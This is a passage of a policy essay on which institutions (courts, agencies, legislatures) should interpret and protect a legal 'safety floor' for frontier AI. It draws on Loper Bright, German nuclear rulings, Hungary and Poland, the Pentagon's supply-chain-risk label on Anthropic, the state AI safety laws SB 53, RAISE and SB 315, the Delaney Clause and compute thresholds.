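| Vaccination of health workers, 2022 | Against | For | For | Against | For |
| Obama's power-plant rule, 2022 | Against | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Biden's student-loan relief, 2023 | Against | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Trump's tariffs, 2026 | Against | Against | For | For | Against |

Thomas, Samuel Alito and the Democratic appointees voted along party lines every time. In his tariff opinion, Gorsuch accused the liberals of inconsistency because they had read broad words generously when agencies wanted to cancel student debt or require vaccines, but now read equally broad words narrowly. He also applied the reversal test, arguing that upholding Trump's tariffs could let a future Democratic president tax petrol cars to fight climate change, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine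 that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

Both groups have a reply to Gorsuch's complaint. Levin thinks the complaint is odd because judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the context differs, and public health has little in common with trade. The conservative dissenters argued that the power to regulate imports clearly includes tariffs and that presidents have wide authority in foreign affairs.

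We can't tell from the votes who is right. Until 2026, a Republican partisan would have voted the same way in all these cases as a principled opponent of executive power, and a Democratic partisan the same way as a principled believer in broad agency powers. Only the tariff case distinguishes the partisans from the principled judges, and a single case may be unusual. Gorsuch and Barrett at least show that a judge can apply the doctrine to presidents of both parties. But a safety floor shouldn't depend on finding judges like them, which is another reason to write it as a list.

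### Writing deference into an AI law

Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* mentioned AI as a subject on which judges would now play a commanding role. Bullock had argued before the ruling that AI regulation would be unusually vulnerable without *Chevron*. Models develop unexpected abilities, which makes technical expertise and quick responses more valuable. Agencies also have to apply old laws to AI, such as the 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and developers can challenge an agency's reading of each unclear phrase.

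Bullock suggested that Congress could tell courts to defer to a named agency on specified provisions of a particular law. In *Autopsy of a Doctrine*, Edmond (2025) proposes the broader step of writing *Chevron*-like deference into an AI agency's founding statute, to protect its interpretations from challenge in court.

It is unclear whether Congress can do this. Ball thinks nothing currently prevents it, because *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can amend. But Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* deference violates the Constitution. *After Chevron*, by the lawyers Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, reads the majority opinion as also suggesting that Congress could not take the power to interpret the law away from judges.

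Even if Edmond's proposal is constitutional, it is a poor fit for a safety floor. He made it before *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets presidents dismiss the heads of nearly all such agencies at will. Under a deference clause, courts would now have to accept each new president's reading of "safety" as long as it was reasonable, as they have already done with the FCC's changing readings of its own statute.

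A better argument for some deference is that officials may otherwise avoid formal rules. Ball worried in 2024 that agencies would govern by guidance and private emails, such as one suggesting that a company delay a model until after an election. Only the company could sue over such a request, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply. The secret framework for reviewing models before release suggests that he was right to worry. But such secrecy also appeals to officials who receive deference, so restoring *Chevron* would probably not end it.

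More modestly, Congress can delegate the definition of a particular term to an agency, which *Loper Bright* expressly allows. Roberts's examples include a law under which nuclear companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. The judge then checks that the agency has stayed within its powers and reasoned properly, and doesn't look for the best definition. Bullock suggested doing the same for "frontier model".

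The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, delegates some decisions to the Under Secretary. It tells the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is big enough to need a new assessment. It also lets the official raise the computing threshold to whatever level "the Under Secretary determines" will best cover dangerous models. Courts would probably defer on both. The bill doesn't delegate the definition of catastrophic risk, so a judge would decide independently what "material", "single incident" and "meaningful human oversight" mean.

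The riskiest delegation concerns developers' frameworks. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover a list of topics "at a minimum", and the Under Secretary may update them as "necessary or appropriate". *Loper Bright* gives "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility. An Under Secretary who wanted to adopt proposal (b) and require political neutrality would cite both phrases. The developer would answer that frameworks cover only catastrophic risks. The developer should win, because the judge decides independently where the agency's power ends.

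Congress could delegate better by letting the agency define the terms that depend on testing and writing the list of harms itself. For example, the agency could define how much a model must improve a novice's chances of making a pathogen before its help counts as "assistance". That threshold will need to change as the tests improve, and a judge has no good way to set it. Since *Chevron's Legacy* warns that courts may find a delegation even where the statute doesn't spell one out, Congress should also state that no official may add a harm to the list.

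## Constitutional courts as guardians of the floor

If the safety floor is part of the constitution, the court that interprets the constitution makes the final decision on what the floor means. Germany has a separate constitutional court for this, while in the United States the Supreme Court does it alongside its other work. Either kind of court could strike down a law that weakens the floor or an official decision that stretches its meaning.

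### The case for judges

The argument for giving such a court interpretive authority goes roughly as follows:

1. Whoever interprets the floor should not gain or lose a job because of a particular reading.
2. Judges with long, secure terms come closer to this than ministers, agency heads or legislators.
3. Judges publish their reasons, so outsiders can check whether they treat similar cases alike.
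4. People who are out of power need an interpreter whom the governing party doesn't control.
5. A constitutional court should therefore have the final say.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, judges have been among the few powerful American officials whom a president cannot dismiss at will. But secure tenure does not keep politics out of choosing them. Germany's constitutional judges serve a single 12-year term and need two-thirds of the votes in one chamber of parliament, so the large parties have to agree on them, which can be slow. In July 2025 a vote on three new judges collapsed after conservatives objected to one candidate's views on abortion, and parliament did not fill the seats until late September.

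Courts that publish their reasons have an advantage over a secret review framework. But the US Supreme Court often decides emergency applications with little or no explanation, and many disputes about a dangerous model would be emergencies.

The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed the fourth premise in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should not impose their own values on elected legislatures, and should step in mainly when the political process has broken down. This happens when those in power keep voters from replacing them, or when a majority persistently disadvantages a minority out of hostility. Ely compared judges to antitrust officials, who act when a market malfunctions but do not set prices.

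Ely's theory supports judges who block proposals (a) and (b), because a government that controls what AI models say about elections or politicians can use that control to stay in office. It gives judges no special claim to decide how much pathogen risk is acceptable, because the political process may be working well on that question.

In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued that parties support strong courts as a kind of insurance when they expect to lose office. Suppose a party gains 1 unit from controlling the interpreter and loses 3 units when its opponents control it, while a neutral court is worth 0 to both. If the party's chance of winning the next election is p, letting the winner control the interpreter is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, to the party. It should prefer the neutral court if its chance of winning is below 75%.

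In Ginsburg's comparison of three Asian democracies, South Korea, where several parties of similar strength negotiated the constitution, created a strong court, while Taiwan, where one party dominated, had a weaker court at first. Three countries are limited evidence, but in 2014 Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg examined 204 countries and also found that electoral competition helped explain which ones adopted constitutional review.

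American parties lose elections often enough that both should want this insurance for a safety floor. The theory explains why parties create courts, but it doesn't show whether judges interpret safety well. It also implies that a party may stop supporting the court once it no longer expects to lose.

### Waldron's case against judicial review

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known argument against this role for courts in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He first asked whether courts make better decisions about rights than legislatures, and thought the evidence inconclusive. Judges consider individual cases carefully, but they can get distracted by precedents and the wording of old texts. Waldron found that British legislators debated the ethics of abortion more directly in the 1960s than the US Supreme Court did in *Roe v. Wade*.

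He argued that if neither institution clearly decides better, fairness should determine which one decides. Citizens who disagree can each vote for a representative, so a legislature gives their views equal weight. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but citizens have no vote in those decisions.

Waldron said that this argument applies only to a society with:

- a representative legislature in reasonably good working order;
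- courts in reasonably good working order;
- a general commitment to individual and minority rights;
- persistent, good-faith disagreement about what those rights require.

Waldron was writing about rights, but his conditions carry over to safety fairly easily. Most people in both parties want to prevent mass deaths, which corresponds to his condition that most people are committed to rights, and they disagree in good faith about how much risk to accept. The verifiers in the earlier example who valued a life at $10 million and $50 million had no hidden motives. On Waldron's view, a legislature should settle that kind of dispute, and nine judges have no better claim to choose the number than nine other people.

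A governing party is less likely to be acting in good faith when it declares its opponents' speech unsafe. It is also doubtful that the US Congress is in good working order, since it left the definition of broadband to agencies and judges for more than two decades. So Waldron's argument is strong for thresholds but weak for proposals that would help incumbents keep power, a distinction close to Ely's.

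Waldron's objection is strongest when the floor is entrenched, because a legislature cannot easily correct the judges' reading of the text. A defender of entrenchment could reply that the people have already decided, by an unusually large majority, and that judges merely apply the decision. But people may agree on the words "material risk" and still disagree about what they mean.

### How German courts handled nuclear safety

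German judges faced similar questions about nuclear power and declined to answer most of them. In the 1970s a neighbour challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage that "the state of science and technology" required. A lower court doubted that such a vague law could authorise such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

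The Constitutional Court upheld the law in August 1978. It held that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, including whether the country should have nuclear power, and that parliament had done so in the Act. Parliament might also have to reconsider its decision if new developments cast doubt on it.

The judges accepted the vague standard, the "state of science and technology", because it becomes stricter whenever scientists discover a new danger, whereas a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date. The standard also required the authorities to refuse a licence if scientists considered a precaution necessary but engineers could not yet build it.

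But the judges did not require absolute safety, which they thought would rule out almost every use of technology. Citizens had to accept any residual risk beyond the threshold of "practical reason". Two years later Justice Stevens reached a similar conclusion in the benzene case, though unlike them he offered two figures.

In December 1985 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, upheld the licence for a reactor at Wyhl. A court in Freiburg had cancelled the licence because the design lacked extra protection in case the pressure vessel burst, but an appeal court had restored it. The Federal Administrative Court held that the law made the executive responsible for investigating and assessing risks, including scientific uncertainties. It said judges should check whether the authorities had gathered enough information and made sufficiently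 cautious assumptions, but should not substitute their own assessment.

This gave the executive less freedom than it seems. In 1998 the same court confirmed the loss of a licence for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had already cost billions, because the authorities had not properly examined the earthquake risk.

Under this division of labour, parliament decides the scope and sets the standard, and the executive establishes the facts and applies the standard to each reactor. Courts check that parliament made the decision and that the executive investigated the facts properly. An official could not have added political bias to the Atomic Energy Act's list of dangers, because that would be an essential decision. But if a German-style law required precautions against death and injury from AI, it would cover the faulty hospital model in proposal (c) without amendment.

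The division is weaker against a politicised executive. If the government chooses the experts who describe the state of science, judges who leave the assessment to the executive may accept a politician's view of the evidence. The procedural check helps only if officials have left gaps in their investigation.

Political decisions also affected the outcome more than the court rulings did. The courts let both projects go ahead, but no utility ever built the reactor at Wyhl, and the Kalkar reactor never produced electricity because the state government would not let it start.

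### Hungary and Poland

A constitutional court can protect a floor only while it is independent. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 53% of the vote in Hungary and 68% of the seats. This gave them the two-thirds majority they needed to amend the constitution alone. They used it against the Constitutional Court within months:

- In July 2010 they changed how parliament nominated judges, so that they no longer needed the opposition's agreement.
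- In October the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. In November parliament removed most of the court's power over tax and budget laws and passed the tax again.
- In 2011 they increased the number of judges from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats.
- In March 2013 they barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments and cancelled the legal force of its rulings from before the new constitution of 2012.

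By then they had chosen most of the judges. The old constitution had one extra safeguard, a rule that four-fifths of parliament had to approve the procedure for drafting a new one. They repealed that rule, which required only a two-thirds vote.

Poland's Law and Justice party won only a narrow majority in October 2015, with 38% of the vote, so it could not amend the constitution. Its opponents had given it an excuse by electing five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal just before the election, two of them to seats not yet vacant. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five. In December the new parliament elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in, although the tribunal ruled that three of the earlier elections had been valid.

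Parliament then passed a law that would have slowed the tribunal, partly by requiring 13 of its 15 judges to hear most important cases. The tribunal struck the law down in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the ruling. By the end of the year the party's allies controlled the tribunal. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of the irregularly elected judges was not a lawful court.

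These governments could change how a constitutional right was interpreted without amending it, and a party could do the same with an entrenched safety floor. Ginsburg's theory fits Hungary well, because a party with two-thirds of the seats and a new electoral law has little reason to insure itself against losing power. It fits Poland less well, since Law and Justice had good reason to think it might lose.

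Entrenchment also makes a captured court harder to repair. If loyal judges declare that political bias is a safety defect, the next parliament cannot overturn their ruling by ordinary law. After Law and Justice lost power in 2023, the new government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings. That limited the damage from judges the government considered illegitimate but left Poland without a constitutional court that both sides accepted.

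The American floor would have a similar weakness. The constitution is hard to amend, but an ordinary statute sets the number of Supreme Court justices, which has been nine since 1869. A party that controlled Congress and the presidency could add four seats and fill them. An amendment that created a safety floor should therefore also fix the size of the court that interprets it.

Germany did something like this in December 2024, with Hungary and Poland in mind, when it wrote the Constitutional Court's 16 seats and 12-year terms into the constitution. But the rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds vote stayed in ordinary law, so a simple majority could still repeal it.

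### Weak-form review

Some countries let judges review laws without giving them the last word, which legal scholars call weak-form review. Waldron argued mainly against the stronger kind.

The "notwithstanding clause" in Canada's constitution lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights, including free expression. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, so voters get a chance to replace the legislators first. Legislatures cannot use the clause against the right to vote.

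In Britain, judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force. In December 2004 the country's highest court declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial violated their rights, and Parliament replaced the policy within three months. Scottish judges made a similar declaration about a blanket ban on prisoners voting in 2007, but ministers took a decade to make only small administrative changes.

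Weak-form review protects better against partisan judges than against a partisan legislature. Proposal (b), for example, treats political bias in a model as a safety defect. If judges sympathetic to one party read political bias into the floor, a legislature with the power to respond could reject their reading. But if a governing party enacted the proposal and a court struck it down, the same majority could restore it the next day under the Canadian clause, and British judges could not strike it down at all.

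The majority would at least have to override a right openly, and its successors could let the law lapse. This did not deter Ontario's government in June 2021. After a judge struck down its limits on outside groups' political advertising in the year before an election, the legislature used the notwithstanding clause to restore them within a week. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the limits in March 2025, by five votes to four, because they violated the right to vote, but Ontario had already held two elections under them.

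A safety floor could use a stricter version, in which legislators need a two-thirds vote to override the court, or their override takes effect only after the next election. Legislators from both parties could then correct a bad ruling, but one party alone would find it hard to overrule a good one.

American judges already have the stronger power, and they would probably use it against proposal (b) on free-speech grounds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that the government may not decide what counts as the right balance of private expression. Courts have not yet settled how far this protects an AI model's answers.

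### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label

In 2026 American courts had to decide how broadly an official can apply a risk label when national security is supposedly at stake. Judges can review an executive decision like this one without overruling a legislature, so Waldron's argument does not apply.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to allow all lawful uses, and it refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges to a designation under one of those laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in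 Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Military procurement law | Suspended the label |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Supply-chain law of 2018 | Refused to suspend the label |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Military procurement law | Ruled the label unlawful |
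| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Supply-chain law of 2018 | Upheld the label by two votes to one |

The military procurement law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that these words refer to covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government had also backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models it had already delivered. Lin accepted that judges owe officials deference on national security, but found no basis for suspecting sabotage "even according maximum deference".

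The 2018 law is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing such a risk, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and those restrictions had stopped government users before. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the company's motives were irrelevant and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

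Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. Otherwise, she warned, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk becoming a national security threat itself. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

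Henderson's reading seems better, since few people would say that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term is manipulating its product. But the majority's reading is not absurd, and the disagreement shows a risk for anyone drafting a safety floor, because even a careful list can become very broad if it ends with "or otherwise" and a general verb. If training a model to refuse military tasks counts as manipulating it, an official could say the same of training a model to give politically slanted answers, which is close to proposal (b).

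The courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Lin found that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. Days before the designation, he had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel its cooperation, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term (passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

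That explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains less well why it needed the label. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have bought something else. The majority answered that Claude was also inside contractors' systems, and that checking each use would have been slow and uncertain. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.

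Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that judges must separate genuine security judgements from pretexts. Judge Lin did this by comparing what officials said about the danger with how they behaved, which doesn't require a judge to know much about AI. The same method would suit a safety floor. An official who calls a model a grave danger while trying to buy it should have to explain the inconsistency.

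So far the courts have narrowed the punishment without ending it. Lin's rulings blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Speed was also a problem, because Lin's first order took 23 days, which is fast for a court, while the export-control order of June 2026 lasted only 18 days.

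The judges did not divide strictly by party. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

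## Legislatures that define safety themselves

The judges in the two Anthropic cases disagreed about the meaning of statutory language, and Congress could end the disagreement by making that language clearer. A legislature that defines safety precisely from the start leaves less for other interpreters to decide.

### The case for elected bodies

Expertise cannot settle which harms belong on the floor's list or how much risk people should have to accept, because these are value choices. Supporters of legislatures conclude that the people who will live with the risk should decide, through representatives they can replace. Legislators can also bargain in ways judges can't, for example by accepting a shorter list of harms in return for stricter audits.

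But the governing majority also has the most to gain from partisan expansion. In 1798, during an undeclared naval war with France, the Federalist majority in Congress passed the Sedition Act, which it defended as necessary for the country's safety. The act made it a crime to publish false and malicious statements about the government, Congress or the president, but not about the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. It clearly failed the reversal test, since the Federalists also set it to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began, and so could be sure that a new president would never use it against them.

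The Federalists followed the normal procedure, so checking for departures from it would not have exposed their expansion as partisan. If a legislature is to interpret the safety floor, the procedure it follows has to be demanding.

A second chamber checks the first only if a different party controls it, and the Federalists controlled both. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and the main check on them will be Trump's veto.

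Supermajorities are more dependable. No party has held two-thirds of both chambers of Congress since January 1967, so a two-thirds rule would in practice require votes from both parties. The Senate's rule that most bills need 60 of 100 votes is weaker, because a simple majority can change it, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. In California, Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so the rule there would have to require some votes from the minority party.

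When legislators vote publicly on a definition, voters can punish them for a bad one. The Sedition Act passed the House 44 to 41, and the Federalists lost the election of 1800, partly over that law. This works best if members vote on the definition separately. The 1996 restriction on gun research was one line in a huge spending bill, so few members had to defend it.

### Three states, one definition

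Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois, so these states' AI safety laws are a useful test of the objection. If majorities usually write their own values into safety laws, these laws should contain some Democratic values.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the FRONTIER Act later did. Both use the same casualty and damage figures and list the same three routes to harm: weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, and loss of control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California text.

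The House bill copied most of the wording of SB 53's definition. SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the House bill covers help that is not publicly available and adds cyber weapons. The House bill also excludes losses in the value of equity. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so a lawyer could at least argue that a stock-market crash counts in California. A Democratic legislature wrote the definition and a Republican congressman adopted it, which is good evidence that it is not partisan.

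New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and its list included conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed it. That might have covered the faulty hospital model in proposal (c), which California's list of crimes leaves out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's.

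Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely resemble those in the other two states' laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Catastrophic risk | Frontier model | Large developer | In force | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | January 2026 | Yearly advice to legislators on whom the law should cover |
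| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Same | January 2027 | An office that can write rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Compulsory audits by an independent third party |

Three one-party legislatures therefore kept their politics out of the definition. They may have done so partly because AI companies lobbied hard and both Newsom and Hochul worried about driving them away. But California's legislators did care about election misinformation. In 2024 they passed separate laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and a federal judge rejected two of those laws in August 2025. The legislators left the subject out of SB 53 even though they had the votes to include it.

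The casualty threshold in SB 53 was a product of bargaining. In July 2025, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people. By September it was 50. No new research explains the change, and none could, because science cannot determine how many deaths make a catastrophe. Elected politicians are probably the right people to negotiate such a number.

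### How much the states left to others

SB 53 lets officials recommend changes to some definitions but not make them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, and it must align its advice with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. In its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so legislators will get regular advice on which companies to cover but not on which harms.

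An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have gone further by requiring a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's legislators delegated more power. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". But New York's courts have been strict about agencies using rules to extend a statute. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down the Public Health Council's restrictions on indoor smoking, although a statute let the council deal with any matter affecting public health. The council had weighed health against business interests on its own, on a subject where legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. In 2014 the same court rejected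 New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. The courts would probably also strike down a rule that added a new harm, such as election misinformation, to the RAISE Act's definition.

All three legislatures set the scope, but California left much of the decision about thresholds to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they respond. It does not specify what probability of 51 deaths is too high. This omission was partly deliberate. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to policies that may not work.

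California's government now thinks AI companies have too much freedom. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on these recommendations with the legislature from January. Officials have to hold the emergency powers, since a legislature cannot meet fast enough to stop a model in an emergency, but legislators could still write the conditions for using those powers.

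### The Delaney Clause

American food law shows how a legislature's definition of safety can become outdated. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that food additives were safe before selling them. James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led an investigation into chemicals in food in the early 1950s, secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause applies at any dose, and officials may not weigh the risk against any benefit.

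Congress had answered both value questions by limiting the clause to cancer and setting the threshold at zero. This was reasonable at the time, because scientists knew of few chemicals that caused cancer and chemists had trouble detecting very small residues. Over the next decades, researchers tested many more chemicals by feeding high doses to rats and mice, and chemists learned to detect residues of a few parts per billion. As a result, the clause applied to more and more food even though its wording hadn't changed.

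In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress suspended the ban and kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

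Officials tried to add an exception for tiny risks. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes under a similar clause for colourings, estimating their lifetime cancer risks at no more than one in 19 billion and one in nine million. A federal appeals court rejected the approvals the next year, although it accepted that the risks were trivial.

The Delaney Clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. It applied when processing concentrated a residue, as in tomato paste, but not to residues in raw food, where the EPA could weigh risks and benefits. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox", because the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would disregard negligible risks, which it put at about one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime.

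Kathleen Les, a Californian, challenged this policy with environmental groups and a trade-union federation. The case concerned the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the appeals court in San Francisco ruled against the EPA, holding that Congress had written an absolute ban that only Congress could relax, however sensible the change might be. *Chevron* was still in force, but it did not help the EPA because the judges found the clause unambiguous.

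The ruling threatened dozens of pesticides. Even so, Congress took until 1996 to remove pesticide residues from the clause and instead require a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, normally with an extra tenfold safety margin for children. The House approved the change by 417 votes to 0.

The clause still covers additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

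The Delaney Clause is encouraging for anyone who fears hollowing out. Administrations of both parties wanted to soften it, and the courts stopped them for decades. But the precise wording that let the courts do so also blocked sensible updates, and the unanimous vote shows that a legislature can be slow even when nobody opposes a change. Correcting a floor that leaves out the hospital model might take just as long.

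### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The computing threshold in the three state laws can cover too much, as the Delaney Clause came to do, and too little at the same time. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the figure to Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and finds no strong technical basis for it. No model on the market had crossed the threshold when the order was issued. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects more than 200 such models by 2030. Many of those will presumably be ordinary by then.

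Meanwhile, some of the most capable models fall below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shared internal data on how the company's models have improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in training methods.

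A fixed computing threshold looks unworkable if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ must fall to 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years to keep covering that ability. If g is 3, the threshold after three years must be about 3.7 × 10²⁴, or 1/27 of the original.

Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, but it has to publish transparency reports only for new models that are also above the threshold. A large developer could therefore release its most capable model yet without a legal duty to report on it, if that model is below the threshold. New York's original act would have closed part of this gap by also covering distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones, but the amendments removed that provision.

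A worse flaw in the FRONTIER Act is that officials could raise its threshold but not lower it. Under the July text from the U.S. House, they would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet more efficient algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the number. A raise-only rule would reassure small companies that fear an overeager regulator, but the 10²⁶ threshold is only a proxy for danger, and no party has a moral commitment to it. Officials should be able to move it in either direction if they explain the change publicly, while legislators keep control of the list of harms.

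The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act lets developers show otherwise and allows the European Commission to change the threshold.

Maldonado would go further by having Congress ask CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would measure the right thing, but somebody has to choose the tests, and CAISI answers to the president. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies limit themselves partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. That measure is not enough by itself, because it misses improvements from later training. In Kaplan's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but, because of later training, scored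 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Some California politicians have concluded that any number set in a statute will become outdated. A new bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may spend on recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

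### Keeping control after delegating

Legislators who let officials adjust a definition can keep some control in several ways. These methods differ mainly in what happens if the legislature does not act, as is usually the case.

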